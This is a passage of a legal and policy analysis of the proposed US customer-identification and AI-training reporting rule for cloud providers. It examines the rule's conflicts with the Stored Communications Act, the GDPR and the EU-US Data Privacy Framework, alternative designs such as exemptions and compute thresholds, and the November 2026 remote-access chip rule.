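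According to BSA, the Act requires the government to get at least a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. BSA argued that some details of a training run might count as content. The proposed rule would have providers send all this to Commerce without a subpoena or a judge's approval. CDT argued that Commerce could not rely on its emergency economic powers to require this, because such general powers cannot override a specific statute. CDT saw no similar problem with the CIP records, which providers would keep themselves.

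This is a strong objection. Its supporters include a group with no cloud business to protect. CDT could also cite an article by a former general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a former Google official who handled government requests for data. The objection also matters directly to Europeans, because a US appeals court held in 2011 that the Act protects foreign citizens.

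The most likely way around the Act's restriction on disclosure is customer consent, which the Act allows as an exception. CDT wrote that this exception does not apply, but it did not explain why a provider could not put consent in its terms of service. Such a term might satisfy American law, but it would not solve the problem under European law, because a start-up cannot consent on its shareholder's behalf.

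SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud providers, also argued that logging customers' IP addresses would amount to using a "pen register", a tool for recording connection data that normally requires a court order. This argument is weaker because the pen register statute exempts providers that record such data to operate and protect their services, as many already do.

The American objection matters in Europe because the European Commission relied on limits in American law when it approved the DPF. A letter from the US Justice Department, annexed to the adequacy decision, describes the Stored Communications Act as one of the laws that restrict investigators' access to stored data. If Commerce could routinely collect the same records without legal process, that description would no longer be complete. A provider would also struggle to tell its European partners that American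 law required it to comply if the demand itself broke American law.

### Could the rule bring down the Data Privacy Framework?

Trade associations made a broader political argument. SIIA predicted that the rule would "likely raise serious doubts about the future of the DPF". Voci warned that anything that appeared to give the US government new access to Europeans' data could provoke a response from the EU. CCIA (2024) and ten other associations suggested more mildly in a joint letter that the rule could "heighten tensions" over the adequacy decision.

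These predictions about European opinion are mainly American. The only European signatory of the joint letter was the Representative of German Industry and Trade, which speaks for German business in Washington. SIIA and the Chamber signed the letter and also wrote their own submissions, so the three are not independent. None quotes a European official or regulator on the proposal. The associations know the market well, but they had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because their members would have to pay for the checks.

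The Commission adopted the DPF adequacy decision in July 2023 with Order 13984 still in force, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) had warned that the order's data collection could disrupt the negotiations. This is only a weak test of the warning, because the Commerce Department had not yet proposed a rule and providers had not had to change anything.

The adequacy decision covers both how companies treat data and how the US government may obtain it. It relies heavily on Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 for intelligence gathering. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, that order strengthened privacy safeguards for signals intelligence, and an accompanying regulation created the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints.

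The proposed rule would not weaken any of this, because a company's report to Commerce is not signals intelligence. For the same reason, the safeguards would probably not cover the reports, and a shareholder whose details reached Commerce could not expect the review court to help. Opponents of the DPF would therefore have a stronger case if they argued that the Commission had never assessed this form of access, rather than that the reports violated Order 14086.

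The DPF has survived one court challenge so far. In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed a case brought by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. The court held that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior independent approval as long as judicial review is available afterwards, according to PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US Data Privacy Framework in Latombe case*. Investigators' demands for individual CIP records seem narrower than bulk collection. The training reports are harder to defend on this reasoning, because the proposal gives the people named in them no obvious way to have the disclosure reviewed.

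Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out the four grounds of appeal, which concern the review court's independence and legal status, bulk collection, and the president's power to secretly update the purposes of that collection. None of the grounds concerns cloud customers' identity data.

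A final rule could still matter in a later case. The General Court judged the adequacy decision on the facts at the time of its adoption, but the Court of Justice has in the past considered later developments (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The Commission can also amend or repeal the decision without a court ruling if American protections weaken (Agence Europe, *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*). Its next evaluation is due in 2027 (Euronews, 2025).

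For now the DPF faces a larger threat from the US Supreme Court. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the DPF, and EU law requires independent oversight. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), published by the privacy group noyb, argues that the DPF's whole structure has collapsed. In July the EDPB asked the Commission to review the decision. Max Schrems, who leads noyb and whose lawsuits ended both earlier frameworks, said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge.

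American and European officials disagree with him. Duball reported that Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the DPF, not government access, and did not affect standard contractual clauses. But a judgment against the DPF over government access could affect the clauses, because companies using them must assess the same American laws.

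Commerce's rule alone would probably not end the DPF, but it would add to the opponents' case at a bad time. The training reports would be more useful to them than the CIP records.

### Calls to exclude American clouds

The associations also feared that the rule would help European governments that want digital sovereignty, meaning less reliance on American technology. Voci expected it to encourage member states to add data localisation requirements to a draft EU security certificate for cloud services. Some versions of that draft would have required non-European providers to store and process data in the EU.

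Such efforts began well before the proposed rule. In 2021 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed policies it thought likely to exclude American providers, including the EU certificate, France's SecNumCloud standard and Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative. Supporters of these policies could already cite the CLOUD Act and the rulings against the DPF's predecessors. The proposed rule would give them another argument, but nobody has measured how much difference it would make.

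A European company that did not want to give its cloud provider data on its shareholders could move to a European provider that runs its own servers in Europe, because the US know-your-customer rule would not cover that provider. Moving to a European reseller of American capacity would not help, because the reseller would have to ask for the same data. Providers that do not depend on American suppliers would gain a selling point even if the rule were compatible with the GDPR.

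## Whether exemptions or a narrower rule would remove the conflict

The proposed rule already gives each provider some freedom to design identity checks to suit its products, its customers and the ways they open accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked whether digital identification or privacy-enhancing technology could be used for these checks. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People can use a wallet to prove a single fact about themselves without handing over a copy of an identity card.

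This flexibility helps with data minimisation only at the verification stage. Risk would determine how a provider checks the data, but the provider would have to collect the same minimum set of data from every foreign customer, whether they wanted a free trial or ten thousand AI chips.

The limits on who may see the records help the provider when it weighs its interests against the customer's, but they do not give it a legal basis or shorten the retention period.

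The bureau added that these limits would not stop providers from sharing threat information with each other or the US government where that was "consistent with applicable law". It did not attach those words to the two-year retention period. Adding them there could remove the direct conflict over objections, if "applicable law" included the GDPR, because a provider could then erase a record when the GDPR required it. A provider with evidence of abuse would have compelling grounds to refuse an objection, which would help address any concern at Commerce that criminals would use objections to get incriminating records erased.

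### The abuse deterrence exemption

The main alternative to customer identification is the abuse deterrence program (ADP) in section 7.306 of the proposal. A provider with an ADP would look for "red flags", meaning patterns or specific acts that suggest malicious activity, such as suspicious identity details or unusual account behaviour. It could respond by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, accepting only trusted means of payment, closing the account or notifying the police. It could decide that no response was necessary.

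If the Secretary of Commerce found that a provider's program for deterring abuse of its services followed good security practice, the provider would no longer need a customer identification program or have to certify one each year. A provider could also seek an exemption for a particular foreign reseller.

An exemption would solve most of the GDPR problems with collection and storage. An exempt provider would not have to ask for a passive shareholder's telephone number or keep old login records for two years. It could collect what its own fraud team needed, and that collection would fit the legitimate interests basis much better.

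Monitoring how people use their accounts also raises difficulties under the GDPR, because it can be more intrusive than recording their addresses. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, so a provider that let an algorithm close a freelancer's account might have to offer a human review.

Commerce would also count voluntary cooperation with investigators in favour of a provider applying for an exemption. After the *Meta* ruling, a company can rarely treat such cooperation as its own legitimate interest, so a provider would find it hard to justify volunteering Europeans' data. Commerce would expect cooperation only where other law allows it. The provider could explain that the GDPR kept it from volunteering European records, but it could not know how much withholding them would hurt its application.

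The exemption does not cover AI training reports. Even an exempt provider would have to report the beneficial owners and login records of a customer training a covered model, so it would still need to collect that data for its largest AI customers.

Critics rightly objected that the standards and timetable for exemptions were vague. A program's ability to deal with red flags must be "sufficiently robust", but the proposal doesn't define how robust that is. The Secretary must consult the heads of the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence departments, and has no deadline for a decision. Commerce expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule, so a provider still waiting for a decision on its exemption would have to start identifying customers anyway. Commerce could have set a deadline for decisions and still kept the standard open enough for providers to adapt as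 attackers change their methods.

Commerce could also revoke an exemption at any time. The provider would then have to ask its European customers for data it had decided it did not need.

### A consortium of providers

An attacker expelled by one cloud company can open an account with another. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a consortium of providers that could make this harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal also includes a consortium, and joining would be voluntary but would count towards an exemption. Members would use "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics" to detect abuse, and the consortium would give smaller providers tools and expertise.

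Such techniques can let two companies find the email addresses that appear on both their lists of suspects without revealing the rest. Each company then learns less about the other's customers, but the GDPR still applies. A match is useful only if a company can connect it to one of its own customers, which makes it personal data.

The consortium's members would need a legal basis, but network security is a recognised legitimate interest, so they could justify sharing signs of abuse more easily than collecting files on shareholders. They would also have to agree on who answers complaints and corrects mistakes, because a false match could cut someone off from several clouds at once. Passing the results to the US government would raise the transfer problem again. The consortium also would not address the AI training reports.

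### Asking for less data

Commerce could remove several problems by redrafting its proposal. Order 13984 requires providers to identify foreign persons who obtain accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this requirement to beneficial owners because the order defines "person" as an individual or an entity. That argument is weak because a passive shareholder who fits this definition still has not obtained an account. Commerce could probably leave shareholders out without a new order. The bureau also called its case for the two-year retention period preliminary and asked for alternatives.

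Executive Order 14110 required the AI training reports to include only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, although it let Commerce ask for more. Commerce chose to add telephone numbers and login times. Without these and the owners' names, a report on a corporate customer would contain almost no personal data, so the GDPR's transfer rules would hardly matter. Commerce would lose some ability to see who was behind a front company, but it could ask about owners when it had reason to suspect one, which would be easier to defend than collecting everyone's details in advance.

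### Covering fewer customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested a much narrower scheme in their 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, before Commerce published its proposal. Their scheme would have applied identity checks only to customers buying enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, and the government would have adjusted that threshold over time.

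A common candidate for such a threshold is 10^26 computing operations, which Order 14110 used as an interim figure for the training reports. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Only companies and other large organisations make purchases of that size, so the GDPR would protect only data about their contacts, administrators and owners.

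If Commerce set the reporting threshold there, most providers would have few or no reports to file. That would make Article 49's last-resort exception for occasional transfers more plausible, though still uncertain. The identity file would stay the same. Egan and Heim's scheme would also have spared ordinary customers the identity checks. But it would have missed the hackers renting small servers who prompted Order 13984.

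The US Chamber of Commerce wanted an exemption for customers in allied countries. This would solve more of the GDPR problem than a high threshold, because providers would no longer need identity files on most Europeans. Order 13984 lets the Secretary exempt any "specific type of Account or lessee", so the Commerce Department may already have the power to grant this exemption. The order allows the standards for exemptions to include a finding of good security practice, but the proposed rule requires that finding, so the Department would have to change the proposed rule.

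Some GDPR duties would remain. The provider would still have to establish where its customers were, and a Dublin subsidiary's customers in Brazil would keep their GDPR rights even if Brazil were not on the list of allies. The exemption could also weaken the rule badly. NSTAC's briefers expected foreign hackers to pose as Americans, and they could pose as Germans just as easily. If providers then demanded proof of residence from everyone who claimed to live in an allied country, they would again be collecting identity documents from Europeans.

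BSA suggested that customers report their own AI training directly to Commerce. The provider would not handle the report, which would avoid the Stored Communications Act, because that Act restricts disclosures by providers but not customers' disclosures about themselves. The French start-up could also omit its shareholder's contact details if Commerce did not ask for them.

But direct reporting could make Article 48 more relevant, because Commerce would be addressing its demand to a company in the EU. Commerce could instead have the provider make reporting a condition of its contract with the start-up. That would probably avoid Article 48 but still require the start-up to have a legal basis and a transfer ground for any personal data. Commerce might also struggle to enforce a reporting duty against a company with no presence in the United States.

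### Waiting for allies to adopt the same rules

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the rule's customer identification requirement, despite its limitations, but advised Commerce to hold back the AI monitoring provisions until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary ones. They thought Commerce had not explained clearly enough what risks the monitoring was meant to address. They also warned that requiring reports only from American providers could drive both good and bad AI developers to foreign providers.

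Following their advice, which was not about the GDPR, would have postponed the reports to Commerce, the part of the proposal closest to a direct conflict. The problems with shareholders' data, retention and objections would have remained. President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 has since had much the same effect.

A matching EU law would be the most complete solution. Feldgoise and Dohmen also recommended harmonising customer identification with allies, because Commerce cannot regulate foreign providers. If an EU law required cloud companies to identify their customers, a provider in Dublin would have a legal obligation that meets Article 6(3). It could also refuse to erase records that the law required it to keep.

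An EU reporting law would not by itself authorise companies to report to the US government. European companies would more likely report to an EU or national regulator, which would need an agreement with the United States to pass the information on. The EU would also have to be willing to pass such a law, and it left customer identification by cloud providers out of the NIS2 Directive.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

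Since 19 November 2026, the United States has had a binding rule on foreign use of AI compute that applies a different test to customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits on chip sales by renting the chips in third countries.

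In 2009 the bureau advised that its export rules did not cover providing cloud computing, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore still rent one in Malaysia.

The new rule requires a chip supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold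 have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak speed as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule applies to their combined computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

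The November rule limits computing capacity, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations measures the total work in a training run. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. The November rule therefore covers much smaller AI projects than a 10^26 threshold would, but only for companies linked to the listed countries.

| | Proposed customer identification rule | November 2026 rule |
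|---|---|---|
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
| Minimum size | None | More than 12 million TPP |
| Main question | Who is the customer, and who owns it? | Where are the company and its ultimate parent based? |
| Who must comply | American providers, which must bind their foreign resellers | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including European data centre operators |
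| Personal data involved | Contact and payment details, owners, login records | Little, unless ownership checks extend to individuals |

The location of a company's headquarters and the name of its parent company are not personal data. A data centre operator in Frankfurt can usually find both in a company register or annual report without asking for anyone's email address, so most of the GDPR questions about legal basis, retention and transfers do not arise.

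The rule does require operators to check their customers. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence", including on "direct or indirect ownership or control by persons" in the listed countries or Macau. The summary has no fixed list of identity data, unlike the proposed CIP. But "persons" can include individuals, so the checks may go further than the licence test, which depends only on where companies are based.

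Suppose the French start-up's 30 percent shareholder lives in Shanghai. The start-up has its headquarters in Paris and no parent company, so the licence requirement would not apply to it on that ground. A cautious operator might still ask where the shareholder lives and how much they own, which would be personal data. This is much less data than the proposed rule would require, but fear of penalties could lead operators to ask for more. Export regulations also generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, while the proposed rule sets a minimum of two. A German operator that recorded the shareholder's details would again have to rely on legitimate interests.

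The November rule is more intrusive in one respect, because Commerce can require a European data centre operator to get a licence itself if the operator starts serving a listed company above the threshold after receiving the chips. A licence application mostly concerns companies and equipment, but if Commerce then asked the operator for the names of a customer's staff, the EDPB's guidance on Article 48 would apply to the request.

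Commerce has used the same approach in related measures. Its guidance tells exporters to establish a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent before shipping advanced chips, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau includes a condition that the recipient run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to stop unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). That condition brings back customer checks, but in places where the GDPR will seldom apply.

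In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The bill does not appear to have become law. Morrison Foerster lists no such statute in its history of the controls, and the November rule extends existing controls on the chips themselves. If the bill became law, its effect on Europeans' data would depend on what Commerce asked providers to collect.

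European governments have so far had more reason to complain about access to chips than about privacy. In January 2025 the European Commission criticised the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule for restricting chip exports to some member states. The November rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, and none of the five countries it newly subjects to chip licences is in the EU. Europeans can comment until 19 January 2027.

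The November rule could not replace the proposed one. It avoids most of the GDPR problems partly because it does not cover small customers, and a hacker who rents one cheap server for an attack will stay far below 12 million TPP. Investigators looking for that hacker need to know who rented the server, and the location of a company's headquarters does not identify the renter.
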